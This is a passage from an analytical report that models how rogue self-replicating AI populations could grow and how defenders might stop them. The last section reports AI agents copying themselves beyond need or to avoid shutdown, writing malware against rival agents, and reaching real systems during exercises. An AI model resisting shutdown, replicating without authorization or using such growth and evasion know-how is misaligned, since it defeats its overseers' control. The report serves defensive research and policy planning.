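The agents were good at recruiting one another. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began soon joined the attack. But these agents were already reading the board, and most had the same problem to solve, so the figure is weak evidence of whether a rogue population could recruit strangers' agents. Participation also rose because OpenAI launched more evaluation runs on July 10 and 11, which a population model would count as inflow, not replication. The agents wanted information about the scorer from Hugging Face's servers, not places to run more agents. When many of their runs ended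 on July 12, the attack lost all of the central coordinators METR had identified, and activity dropped sharply.

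## Repeated releases, newer models and selection among variants

The growth equations so far describe units of one fixed kind, with every new unit coming from an existing one. In real populations, people may also keep releasing agents, more agents may escape, and units may switch to a better model or pass altered instructions to their successors. These processes can allow a population to persist or grow when it would otherwise have died out.

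### New arrivals from outside

Suppose that each unit leaves 0.5 successors on average, so its reproduction number is well below 1, and that ten new units escape in every generation. The population settles at 20 units, because 20 units leave ten successors and ten more arrive. Cadotte gives the general rule as

U(t + 1) = bU(t) + F(t)

U is the number of rogue units, b is the average number of successors each one leaves, and F is the number that arrive from outside each generation. If F is constant and b is below 1, U settles at F/(1 − b). Ten arrivals per generation sustain 20 units when b is 0.5, 100 when it is 0.9 and 1,000 when it is 0.99.

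If escapes grow by 10% a generation, the rogue population eventually grows at that rate too. If there are no rogue units at the start and ten escape in the first generation, there are about 43 units after 10 generations, 180 after 25 and nearly 2,000 after 50, even though every lineage is dying out.

Ecologists call this a *source–sink* system, in which one population keeps supplying another that would decline on its own. In Cadotte's version, the source is an authorized population. Suppose a company has 10,000 agents, that number grows by 10% a generation, and one agent in a thousand makes an unauthorized copy each generation. Ten copies then escape in the first generation, as in the example above, and the number of escapes grows by 10% a generation. In the long run there is one rogue unit for every 600 authorized agents, so both populations double about every seven generations. An evaluator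 who tested only the rogue units would find that each leaves fewer than one successor on average, and might wrongly conclude that the rogue population was shrinking.

Cadotte's paper is a single-author preprint from November 2026, but this result is easy to check by hand and follows established mathematics for populations with immigration. It is uncertain how the result applies to real agents. Cadotte acknowledges that applying it would require evidence about how the agents in a deployment reproduce.

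Another of his results matters less in practice. If escapes fall in the pattern 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on, the rogue population shrinks toward zero, but its sum over all generations is infinite. The sum grows so slowly that it is only about 150 after a thousand generations.

Repeated releases also matter when R is above 1, because a small population can still die out by chance. If someone releases one unit a month and each has a 10% chance of starting a lasting population, the chance that at least one succeeds is 72% after a year and 92% after two. A few failed releases are therefore weak evidence that later ones will fail.

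### Lineages that grow only together

Two lineages can also rescue each other without any arrivals. Cadotte suggests that one might supply credentials that the other needs to replicate, while the second supplies computing capacity or storage. In his example, each lineage alone shrinks by a quarter every generation. With a partner, its size changes each generation by the factor

0.75 + 0.75x/(1 + x)

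where x is the size of the partner lineage. Let x be in thousands. If both lineages start with 1,000 units, their combined size rises from 2,000 to about 4,500 after five generations and 128,000 after 15. Either one alone would have fallen to about 13.

A lineage grows whenever its partner has more than 500 units. If both start at the same size below 500, both die out. This threshold resembles the critical population size for joint attempts, but it comes from an exchange between different kinds of unit. Cadotte chose the numbers to show that such growth is possible, and his equation has no limit on machines or money. The result is a reason to test lineages together, but it is not evidence that real agents would trade in this way.

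### Switching to a newer model

A rogue population can become more capable without doing any research. When a developer releases a better open-weight model, units can download it and carry on with the same instructions, tools and accounts.

Switching to a model that succeeds more often can reverse a population's decline. With a yield of 1, weekly losses of 20% and a success probability of 15%, a population of 1,000 units shrinks to about 270 in six months. If the survivors then switch to a model that succeeds 30% of the time, they grow to about 3,700 over the next six months.

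Palisade's results are weak evidence of jumps of roughly this size. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never produced a working replica on the first server, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model of the same size, did so in 4 of 31 runs. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance.

Leaks can have the same effect as releases. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) describes a fictional future in which a stolen frontier model quickly replaces most of the models that rogue units had been running. Without a leak, rogue units would have to wait for a comparable model to be released. In a separate comment, Ånestrand writes that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months, and he expects rogue AI to trail by about as much.

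The delay would be longer for many units, because the strongest open-weight models may not fit on their machines. A unit on one A100 that switched to a model needing two H100 processors would have to earn at least three times as much to cover its rent, or steal a better machine.

A newer model might also refuse to continue, even with the old model's instructions still in place. An upgrade can therefore raise capability while lowering the propensity to continue, unless someone has already trained the refusals away.

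### Could a rogue population train its own models?

In Ånestrand's scenario, rogue units in late 2026 can improve themselves only through *fine-tuning* (further training of an existing model on a limited set of examples) and better software around the model, because they lack the compute for anything more ambitious. Rough arithmetic supports this compute limit.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of text. Training a model with 27 billion parameters from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. A single A100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 620 years. Renting enough A100s to finish sooner would cost about $8 million at $1.50 an hour each.

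A population of 10,000 units that each had $14 a day left after rent could save about $8.1 million in 58 days. If it spent the surplus on new units at $300 each instead, it would grow about fifteenfold in the same time, provided that work and machines did not run short. Its scattered machines would be poorly suited to training a model, because processors in a large training run have to exchange data constantly and ordinary internet connections are slow. The population could instead download a newly released open-weight model for free.

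Fine-tuning is far cheaper. By the same arithmetic, training on 100 million tokens would take about 36 hours on one A100 and cost about $54, if the unit trains only a small set of added weights so that the job fits in memory. Every other unit with the same model could then copy the result. Air and colleagues expect that fine-tuning could raise replication rates. A large population would also have more records of successes and failures to train on, so growth could improve its chance of success even if its members never worked on an attempt together.

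### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

If units differ and some multiply faster, the population comes to resemble its fastest-growing members. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that this process will shape AI development as a whole and favor selfish systems. He calls a system "selfish" if it spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. His argument starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection.

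*Variation* requires that individuals differ. Hendrycks expects many AI agents rather than one dominant system, with companies, armies and private users adapting them to different purposes. Rogue units could likewise differ because the people who release them would give them different instructions.

*Inheritance*, which Hendrycks calls retention, requires that each version resemble the one before. Direct copying easily satisfies this condition, since a rogue unit that copies its weights and instructions passes on almost all of its traits. Weaker forms of influence, such as imitating an earlier system or reusing its training data, also satisfy it.

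*Unequal copying* requires that some variants spread faster than others. In a market, people adopt AI that is useful or only appears useful. A rogue population doesn't need to please buyers to spread, except where it earns money from clients. Units that find machines faster or avoid shutdown for longer leave more successors.

These conditions imply that some traits will spread, but not which ones. Hendrycks argues that selection will favor selfish agents because they have fewer restrictions and therefore more options. An agent told only to avoid getting caught can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and more. He accepts that evolution sometimes produces cooperation, as in ants, but argues that the conditions for cooperation are mostly absent between AI and people.

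Hendrycks also expects AIs to evolve through several generations within minutes. Palisade's measurements suggest a slower pace for rogue units, since one replication took 30 to 60 minutes even on servers that were easy to break into. At that pace, they could still go through far more generations in a year than any animal population does.

### Do exact copies vary enough?

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, sets out the standard equation for the effect of selection when successors are identical to their parents:

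rise in average fitness per generation = variance of fitness ÷ average fitness

*Fitness* here means the number of successors a unit leaves. If half of the units leave 1 successor and the other half leave 1.4, average fitness rises from 1.2 to about 1.23 in one generation. If all units are the same, the variance in fitness is zero and selection changes nothing.

Digital copies can be perfect, which is a serious difficulty for the argument that selection would shape AI populations. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) states that modern AI systems do not naturally have heritable variation, and that selection by itself makes a population more uniform. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich point out that most computer viruses multiply without mutating. They object that Hendrycks does not explain whether new AI variants would come from copying errors or from deliberate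 changes.

Copying errors are an unlikely source of variation, since routine file checks catch most of them. But besides its weights, a unit has instructions, tools and working notes, which its successors can inherit and revise. Palisade's tests of later hops may be an example. If successors did worse because of differences in how earlier agents set up their machines, then the copies inherited harmful differences.

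A small difference in prompt wording could be enough for selection, since wording affected how often Palisade's models refused. Suppose that 950 units carry a prompt that their model refuses 60% of the time, and 50 carry a version that it refuses 10% of the time. Attempts that go ahead succeed 30% of the time, the yield is 1, and weekly losses are 20%. The larger group shrinks by 8% a week, while the smaller one grows by 7%. The total falls to about 400 after 20 weeks and then recovers to about 860 after 40, when 95% of units carry the second prompt. Neither kind of unit has changed, but a forecast based on the first few months would have predicted extinction. Cadotte similarly concludes that selection can push a population's average rate of unauthorized copying above a certified safety limit even though each agent's own rate stays the same.

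New arrivals give selection more chances to find a variant that can grow. Cadotte compares this with a pathogen that spreads poorly in a new host species but gets another chance to adapt each time it crosses over. In the opening example, ten arrivals a generation sustain 20 units. If one unit in a thousand is a variant that can grow, and one in three such variants founds a lasting line, a lasting line starts about once every 150 generations. If b is 0.9, the same arrivals sustain 100 units, and a lasting line starts about once every 30 generations.

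Upgrading to newer models weakens selection among variants. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection becomes less effective when improvements pass freely between lineages. If every unit downloads the same new model, the differences that had built up in their weights disappear, and selection can act only on what survives the switch, mainly instructions, notes and tools.

Frequent changes can also favor reliability over speed. Harris describes an effect known in biology as *survival of the flattest*, in which a variant with moderate fitness beats a fitter one whose offspring are more easily damaged by mutation. For example, a unit that leaves 2 successors, half of which work, has 1 working successor. It will lose out to a unit that leaves 1.5 successors, 90% of which work, because that unit has 1.35 working successors.

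Harris's own model covers AI systems that design their successors, so changes are large and deliberate. Fitness need not rise in this model, and can even fall to zero, because a system may design successors that are worse at reproducing. But if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of successors just like itself, fitness approaches the highest level the population can reach. A rogue unit that can copy its files exactly seems to meet the condition about successors. Exact copying would therefore limit the supply of new variants but preserve any good ones that appeared.

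Harris assumes that people decide how much compute each system's descendants receive, which would not be true of a rogue population, and leaves communication between systems out of the model. In the model, selection favors deception as well as real ability if deceiving people adds to reproductive success. This finding may still apply to units that depend on customers or cloud providers.

### Domesticated and feral AI

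Boudry and Friederich's main objection to Hendrycks is that he defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that follow only when nobody is guiding the selection. Dogs meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because people decided which dogs would reproduce. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that developers and users select AI for usefulness, which leads to flattery rather than a desire to dominate.

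Hendrycks's partial answer is that competition between companies could reward systems with weak constraints even if nobody wants that result. Boudry and Friederich agree that a market can produce outcomes no participant intended. They also warn that "domesticated" AI is not necessarily safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and armies may want lethal AI.

Their objection applies much less to a rogue population. They compare AI that copies itself without supervision to domestic animals that "go feral", and they agree with Hendrycks that competition among such systems could be a grave danger. Boudry returns to the subject in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), which calls Darwinian selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as well as in living things. They and Hendrycks disagree mostly about whether AI will go feral in this way.

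Boudry and Friederich add that intelligent systems might plan their own evolution, in which case it would not be blind. Selection would still operate, because units that designed successors for some purpose other than spreading would tend to leave fewer of them. If people continued to restock the population, they would also keep some influence over it by choosing what to release.

### The Rogue Replication Timeline

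Ånestrand's scenario combines releases, upgrades and selection. It is an alternative to the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario *AI 2027*, departing from it in mid-2026. The first model able to replicate over the cloud without human control appears in early 2026. About six months later, a developer openly releases a model that is capable enough to do this, and people send out copies with money and instructions. The number of rogue instances reaches about 100,000 by November 2026, about a million after the frontier model Agent-2 leaks in early 2027, and 1.7 million by mid-2027.

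The early growth is fast. If the first wave consisted of 100 units, the population would have to double every 12 days to reach 100,000 in four months. If it consisted of 1,000, the doubling time would be 18 days. At a rent of $36 a day and a start-up cost of $300 per unit, a population that doubled every 12 days would have to earn about $53 per unit per day, even if it never lost a unit. Rent for all 100,000 would come to $3.6 million a day. In the scenario, money from the people who release the units and illegal income cover some of these costs, but it still assumes that most units can earn enough to support themselves, which no experiment has yet shown an agent doing.

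Growth then slows. If the three population figures refer to the starts of November, April and July, they lie close to a logistic curve with a ceiling of about 2 million and an early doubling time of five weeks. Extending this curve backward gives about 10,000 units in July 2026, so the first wave must have been very large or have grown much faster than the later population. The 2 million ceiling is consistent with Ånestrand's comment that Agent-2 is too large a model for the population to exceed a few million.

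Selection explains much of the scenario's mix of goals. Income-seeking units make up 70% of the population in November 2026, partly because they start with more resources and partly because they concentrate on earning money to pay for more copies. Another 20% carry out cyberwarfare, and 7% have miscellaneous goals. Only 3% are destructive, because defenders target them first. The destructive group never disappears because other units keep turning destructive, which makes it a sink of the kind Cadotte describes. If 0.1% of the other units turned destructive each day, the group would stay at 3% of the population as long as it lost about 3.3% more of its members per day than the others did.

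The forecast of capability was partly right. In Palisade's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B both broke into servers and got working models running on them. But those servers had planted weaknesses, so the tests don't show that either model could sustain itself on the open internet, as the scenario's system can.

The forecast of a large population has no such support. Crawley and Tanaka, writing after the July attack on Hugging Face, and Zhou and Freeman, writing in October, still treated such growth as a future possibility. Cadotte's November preprint treats the deliberate release of self-replicating agents as a threat scenario. The year's largest incident also began inside an AI company, whereas the scenario has no breakout from one until October 2027. The agents involved were not trying to copy themselves onto other machines.

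A few rogue units could exist without anyone reporting them, but the 100,000 in the scenario would be hard to miss. By then they have caused a brief public panic, and governments around the world have formed teams to hunt them down.

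## How defenders change the growth rate

Defenders can slow the growth of a rogue population by making its attempts fail more often, removing its units sooner, raising its costs or cutting off arrivals from outside. The table shows which quantity in the growth models each defense changes. The first three rows use the earlier example, in which κ = 1, q = 0.3, the population loses 20% of its units a week, and each attempt takes a week.

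| Defense | What changes | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Patching flaws, replacing stolen passwords | Success probability falls | Growth stops when q falls from 0.3 to 0.2 |
| Closing accounts, seizing or cleaning machines | Losses rise | Growth stops when weekly losses rise from 20% to 30% |
| Limiting requests and file transfers | Attempts take longer | Growth stops when an attempt takes a week and a half |
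| Checking the identity of people who rent compute | Each unit costs more | A one-time cost of $300 lengthens the doubling time from 15 days to 30 for units that earn $50 a day |
| Protecting model weights | Inflow falls | If each unit leaves 0.5 successors, halving ten arrivals a generation cuts the population from 20 to 10 |

Slower attempts have a large effect because losses continue at the same weekly rate between attempts. If each attempt took two weeks, the average unit would still last five weeks but would add only 0.75 units.

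Protecting model weights helps most against a population that depends on new arrivals. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) urges governments to better secure model weights and algorithmic techniques. Better security can prevent escapes of closed models, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded or stop a population that is already growing by itself.

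Patching has a different limit, since attacks can begin before a patch exists. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarizes a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and estimates that attackers begin exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before its patch appears. Until then, defenders have to rely on limiting access and removing intruders.

### Growth before the first response

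If a population doubles every T days and defenders take L days to respond, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) before they act. With a doubling time of 15 days, defenders face four times the original population if they respond after 30 days, and 16 times if they respond after 60 days.

To show how far detection lags behind replication, Air and colleagues compare their 30 to 60 minutes per copy with the 10 days a typical company took to detect an intruder, according to Mandiant's 2024 report. In the latest figures, from the 2025 investigations, the median *dwell time*, the period an intruder goes undetected, rose from 11 days to 14, according to Kutscher. Mandiant (2026) attributes much of the increase to a subset of intruders who stay hidden longer, often on network equipment that lacks normal monitoring.

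Taken literally, the comparison implies that a population doubling every hour would double 336 times in 14 days and contain more copies than there are atoms in the observable universe. In practice, it would run out of machines on the second or third day. The 30 to 60 minutes also exclude the time needed to find a suitable machine.

The next table adds that search. It assumes 45 minutes per attempt, Claude Opus 4.6's 81% success rate whenever the search finds a usable machine, and no losses before defenders respond.

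| Attempts that find a usable machine | Doubling time | Growth in 1 day | Growth in 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 | 6.7 hours | 12-fold | More units than machines |
| One in 100 | 2.7 days | 1.3-fold | 37-fold |
| One in 1,000 | 27 days | 1.03-fold | 1.4-fold |

Detection within 14 days is far too slow in the first case, but in the last case it happens before the population has grown by 50%.

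Dwell time also affects losses, because companies find intruders at different times. Suppose each company has the same chance of finding an intruder on any given day, and removes it at once. A median dwell time of 14 days then means that about 5% of units disappear daily and the average unit lasts 20 days. If one attempt in 1,000 finds a usable machine, a unit adds about 0.5 new units in that time, so ordinary detection would be enough to shrink the population. The population would grow if more than about one attempt in 520 found a machine.

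Stealth could reverse that result. Kutscher reports a median dwell time of 122 days for espionage. Units with the same median would last 176 days on average, and each would add about 4.6 others even if only one attempt in 1,000 found a machine. But routers and similar devices, which are some of the best hiding places for spies, are unsuitable for a rogue unit because they have little storage and no processor capable of running a large model. An agent there would have to send its reasoning requests to another machine, creating traffic that defenders could find.

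These estimates probably understate the lifetime of a unit, since Mandiant can't count intrusions that nobody discovers, and intruders aren't always removed once discovered. Kutscher describes a backdoor that survives reboots and standard cleanup and has gone unnoticed for nearly 400 days. Many companies keep activity logs for only 90 days, so when they discover an intrusion that old, they can't tell how the intruder got in and may leave the same route open.

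By contrast, the first alert would almost certainly come within a day if 100 units were at separate companies and each had a 5% daily chance of being detected. That alert would speed up the response to the whole population only if the company recognized that its intruder was part of a larger group and warned others. Outside warnings already matter, since only 52% of the organizations in Mandiant's investigations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves.

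Defenders can take time to recognize a threat, as when OpenAI resumed its evaluations in July 2026 without grasping the significance of its agents' notes to one another. Governments may also hesitate until they know who is responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants acted as a US National Security Council committee facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attribution emerged as a key need in shaping the international response.

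### How much cleanup would stop AgentWorm

*AgentWorm* gives the most explicit calculation of how much cleanup an outbreak would require. The worm's self-spreading instruction infects people's existing agents by rewriting their configuration files, so an outbreak adds no AI systems or compute.

The projection covers 40,000 agents on the OpenClaw platform and assumes that an agent can catch the infection again after its operator cleans it. With five contacts per cycle and the 84% success rate of the most vulnerable model, one infected agent becomes 5.2, counting itself, when all its contacts are uninfected. If operators then clean half of them, 2.6 remain, so the infection still spreads. The share of agents infected in the long run is

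1 − ln[1/(1 − g)]/ln(1 + ka)

where k is the number of contacts per cycle, a is the success rate, and g is the share of infected agents cleaned per cycle. With k = 5, a = 0.84 and g = 0.5, this gives 58%. To eradicate the infection, operators have to reduce each group of 5.2 to fewer than one, which means cleaning more than 81% per cycle.

The result depends heavily on the number of contacts, which is an assumption.

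| Contacts per cycle | Infected in the long run if operators clean half (84% success) | Cleanup needed for eradication (84% success) | Cleanup needed for eradication (40% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 46% | 29% |
| 2 | 30% | 63% | 44% |
| 5 | 58% | 81% | 67% |
| 10 | 69% | 89% | 80% |

*AgentWorm* concludes that more frequent cleanup cannot by itself prevent a widespread outbreak. Its formula supports only the narrower claim that cleaning half the infected agents per cycle fails when agents have two or more contacts and infection succeeds at the average rate across the models. Whether operators can clean 81% per cycle depends on how long a cycle lasts. They might manage it if agents met five others a week, but probably not if agents met five an hour.

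Preventing infection looks more practical than repeated cleanup. In tests on four models, written warnings in an agent's instructions reduced the worm's success rate from 65% to between 37% and 55%, depending on how specific the warnings were. At 37%, with five contacts, operators would still have to clean 65% of infected agents per cycle. Running the agent's tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose changes disappear after each session, reduced the success rate to zero because the worm could no longer alter the real configuration file.

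The researchers also tested a more familiar precaution, restricting which commands an agent could run. The harmful command never ran, but the instruction still took hold in 75% of trials and spread to other agents in 70%. The restriction protects the owner from some of the damage but leaves the agent able to infect others. An operator who watched only for harmful commands would miss these infected agents, and the cleanup rate would fall.

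None of the 82 valid configuration files that the researchers found on GitHub enabled the sandbox. If operators cleaned half of infected agents per cycle, the infection would die out once about 76% of agents had sandboxes, assuming each infected agent contacts five random agents per cycle and infects 84% of those without sandboxes. At the paper's baseline cleanup rate of 5%, about 99% of agents would need sandboxes. These figures may overstate how much protection is necessary, because the test platform was simpler than real chat channels, where people might notice a suspicious request and intervene.

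### Defenders who react to population size

Crawley and Tanaka suggest extending the model so that losses rise with population size. Such losses can limit how large the population grows. Suppose weekly losses in the example start at 20% and rise by one percentage point for every 100 units. Growth then stops at 1,000 units, when losses reach 30%. If losses stayed at 20%, the same population would keep doubling until it ran short of machines or money.

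A delayed reaction makes this ceiling less reliable. If defenders respond to the size the population had several weeks earlier, it can pass 1,000 before losses catch up, then fall back as defenders continue to respond to the earlier peak. These swings fade if the delay is seven weeks, about one doubling time, but continue indefinitely if it is more than about 16 weeks. An observer could then mistake a low point for success.

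The fraction of a population that defenders remove each week could also fall as the population grows, because defenders have limited staff. Suppose a population would grow by 10% a week without any special response, and an emergency team can remove at most 50 units a week. At 400 units, the population gains 40 a week and loses 50, so the team eliminates it in about 16 weeks. At 600, it gains 60 and loses 50, so it keeps growing even with the team at full capacity. The population must therefore exceed a critical size of 500 to grow, even if the units never help one another.

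The team therefore has to act before the population reaches the critical size of 500, which takes 16 weeks from a population of 100. If the population grew twice as fast, the critical size would drop to 250, and the population would reach it in less than five weeks. Automated removal would help by raising the limit of 50. A patch or closed account that removed many units at once could still work after the deadline.

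### Populations that adapt or stay small

When defenders close one route, units that use another may survive. If 90% of units depend on one cloud provider and the provider expels them all, the other 10% can restore the population in 3.3 doublings, or 23 weeks in the running example. The restored population would use the survivors' methods, so a second expulsion by the same provider would achieve little.

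Some botnets have recovered from takedowns. In January 2021, police in several countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a botnet that delivered malware for other criminals. In April, they used those servers to remove Emotet from infected machines. It returned in November, when machines in a separate botnet, TrickBot, began installing it. Microsoft and its partners had tried to disable TrickBot's servers in October 2020, but TrickBot survived.

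In a population model, the Emotet takedown counts as a huge loss, followed by new inflow that people supplied. A rogue AI population released by people could return in the same way, even if defenders thoroughly removed the first wave. The takedown might also be harder to repeat, because Emotet's machines took orders from central servers, and AI units that made their own decisions would not need them. Many of those units might still share a provider, a payment account or a software flaw.

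A population could also try to stay below the size that provokes a strong response. It would replace only the units it lost, holding its reproduction number at 1 by choice. Outside observers would find it hard to distinguish it from a population that couldn't grow, and they could infer little from its past growth about how fast it could expand later.

The units would have difficulty limiting their numbers, though. They would need some way to estimate how many others existed, and any variant that ignored the limit would leave more successors than the rest. Exact copying would make such variants appear more slowly. A small population is also easier to destroy with a single patch or account closure, so staying small to avoid detection increases the risk of extinction by bad luck.

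### Can anyone lock down compute?

In 2024, AI safety researchers and others disputed whether defenders could stop a rogue population from renting or buying processors. Segerie (2024) began the dispute with *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, where he called for a nonproliferation treaty because he thought the world was approaching a point of no return. He argued that completely eradicating an agent would cost too much once it could hide and adapt, since it needed to survive in only one place to spread again.

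One skeptic replied that crime might be hard to prevent, but that it would be relatively easy to stop rogue systems from spending the proceeds on compute. The skeptic added that more copies would make the population easier to detect and shut down. Another argued that rogue systems would operate at the fringes of society, under constant pressure from defenders, and would have to hide from law enforcement as soon as they spent large sums.

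The main reply was that many untracked processors already exist, from gaming cards to data center chips, and that sellers often ask buyers few questions. Rogue units could also pay people or front companies to buy processors for them. If the United States and its allies imposed strict controls, units could move to countries with laxer rules. One participant reported in 2024 that they had rented three servers, each with eight H100 processors, the week before without any identity check. That anecdote doesn't show how well determined enforcement would work.

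The two sides were partly arguing about different goals. The participant who thought a lockdown would fail accepted that governments could exclude rogue systems from most of the world's supply, and that the rogue systems' position would worsen as controls improved. This participant claimed only that shutting down every unit might be very hard, especially if the population split into dozens or hundreds of cells with separate security. If each cell had a 95% chance of being caught, independently of the others, the chance of catching them all would be 60% with 10 cells and 0.6% with 100.

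Partial control may still help a great deal, because it lowers the carrying capacity. With an initial reproduction number of 1.5, a population with a carrying capacity of 100 units could last almost indefinitely. If only 30 machines were available, the carrying capacity would be 10 units, and the population would die out by chance after about three years on average, provided nobody restocked it.

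Controls such as identity checks would also work better against larger models. One participant estimated that a hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 20 servers with eight H100s each, and that an ordinary data center connection between them would be barely fast enough. At the H100 prices Air and colleagues quote, renting those servers would cost roughly $9,600 to $15,400 a day. A provider could reasonably investigate every new customer who spent that much, but investigating everyone who rents a single A100 for $36 a day would be far more burdensome.

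The dispute also raised doubts about whether governments would try to shut down autonomous AI systems. One participant put the chance that humanity would hunt down and shut down all of them at about 60%. Some people might welcome profitable agents or see little harm in them, and by the time opinion changed, there could be more agents than the first response team could handle.

### RAND's options of last resort

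If ordinary defenses failed, governments might consider measures that damage shared infrastructure. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three such measures for RAND, a policy research organization. He assumes an imminent catastrophe and considers only options with global reach that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He excludes more limited steps, such as cutting power to a data center.

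The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that could damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Nobody could know the effect in advance, because ordinary building materials weaken the pulse and data centers may be especially well shielded. The pulses could also collapse power grids and lead countries that took them for an attack to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

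Even a very effective pulse might only delay the population. In the running example, destroying 99% of the units would set the population back by 6.6 doublings, or 46 weeks, if the remaining units still had machines and power. During those weeks, people would lack much of the equipment they needed to find the remaining units. Vermeer therefore argues that a pulse makes sense only if it harms the AI more than it harms humanity's ability to respond.

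Defenders could target replication directly by shutting down the internet. One method targets the system that networks use to route data to each other, but this would require control of nearly all the largest network operators, most of which are probably outside the United States. Another targets the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organizations that run these servers have headquarters in the United States, so Vermeer considers this the more manageable option. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but a capable AI could avoid the need for them by storing the numerical addresses.

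Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. It has more than 1,500 active exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain. The shutdown would also disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control and critical infrastructure, causing massive economic harm.

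Vermeer stresses that an internet shutdown would contain a rogue AI without eradicating it. The growth equation shows how long containment might have to last. If a shutdown stopped all additions and the population still lost 20% of its units a week, 1,000 units would take about eight months to fall to one. Defenders would also have to coordinate without the internet, and if this halved their removal rate, the shutdown would have to last about 16 months.

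Vermeer's third option is to release specialized AI tools against the rogue population. One type, which he calls *digital vermin*, would copy itself onto available machines and compete for their computing power, lowering the rogue population's carrying capacity. Another would find and delete rogue units, raising the population's losses. Both would do less deliberate damage than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but they remain speculative, and their makers could lose control of them. Because digital vermin would replicate, defenders would also need a way to remove them afterward.

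Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a globally distributed rogue AI, and that governments should concentrate on preventing such a population and coordinating plans before a crisis. The case for early action holds even without his catastrophic scenario, because removing 50 units a week can eliminate a population of 400, but after a few months' delay the only options left may be measures that harm everyone.

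## What tests have found at each step from first copy to self-supporting population

The time defenders have to respond depends partly on how much of the replication process AI systems can already complete. A system has to try to replicate, obtain model weights or access to a model, start a working copy, pay for it and keep it running. The copy then has to do the same. Researchers have tested each of these steps to some extent, but none of the main tests covers all of them with a single system.

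RepliBench, UK AISI's benchmark, is the broadest test, with 86 tasks in 20 families. In 2025 the best model scored above 50% on 15 of those families. These scores, like the rise to 60% that UK AISI measured by 2025, show what models can do when asked. SOCK (Chavarria, Raizada and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark of self-replication, also measures this.

### Trying to replicate

Propensity is a multiplier in the growth equation. If units try to replicate in only a share *a* of attempt periods, each adds *a*κq units per period instead of κq. In the running example, with κ = 1, q = 0.3 and μ = 0.2, the population shrinks if *a* is below two-thirds. This matters mainly for self-started populations, since a person who releases a population can raise *a* to nearly 1 by instructing the units to replicate.

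Most replication tests tell the model to replicate. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* objects that the models in the first study by Pan and colleagues "followed orders" when they copied themselves. The objection is fair if someone presents the result as evidence of AI escaping on its own initiative, but it does not affect the finding that the models could copy themselves.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested what models do when nobody mentions copying. They ran each agent as a service on a computer cluster and told it to keep its workload at a healthy level as requests increased, which it could do by adding copies of itself. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both added copies in all ten of their trials, but Claude added 20 in total, exactly as many as it needed, while Qwen added 66.

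In a second test, the agent had to keep a service available while an automated process kept removing copies of it. Of 21 model variants, 18 launched at least one copy, and 11 launched more than required at least once. Claude Sonnet 4, which had been restrained in the first test, launched too many in nine trials out of ten. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports the same results from the same laboratory, so the two publications count as one experiment.

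It is debatable whether this behavior shows a propensity for rogue replication. Adding copies is a normal remedy for an overloaded service, and an engineer with the same instructions might have done the same. A variant of the first test gives better evidence, because it forbade the agent to consume any of the cluster's resources. Under this ban, OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in two trials instead of nine, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped completely. Qwen3-32B still made copies in nine trials. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models all complied with the ban, but their table shows Claude Sonnet 4 making copies in all ten trials.

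They also told agents that failure would lead to shutdown. o4-mini's count then rose from two trials to three, which they interpret as a sign that survival pressure can override a ban. A difference of one trial in ten could easily be chance. Their evidence that reasoning restrains models is similarly weak. In the first test, Qwen3-32B overshot in eight trials with its reasoning mode on and ten with it off. For the second test, the two publications report the same two results for this model but with the labels swapped, so it is unclear which mode overshot more.

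Other reports describe replication that nobody requested. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, some models copied themselves during an unrelated task after noticing that people planned to shut them down. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes a test in which three agents, unaware of one another, had to translate the same software into different programming languages. When they noticed the conflicting changes, they wrote self-replicating malware within four hours to disrupt their rivals. A copy of such malware adds a member to an AI population only if it runs an AI system that can help add more members, and ThaiCERT does not describe any that did.

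The closest thing to a field test is a set of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. According to Anthropic, they happened during cybersecurity exercises in which the models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The incidents comprised seven runs, each involving a single instance of Claude and 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, and none of the incidents produced a rogue population.

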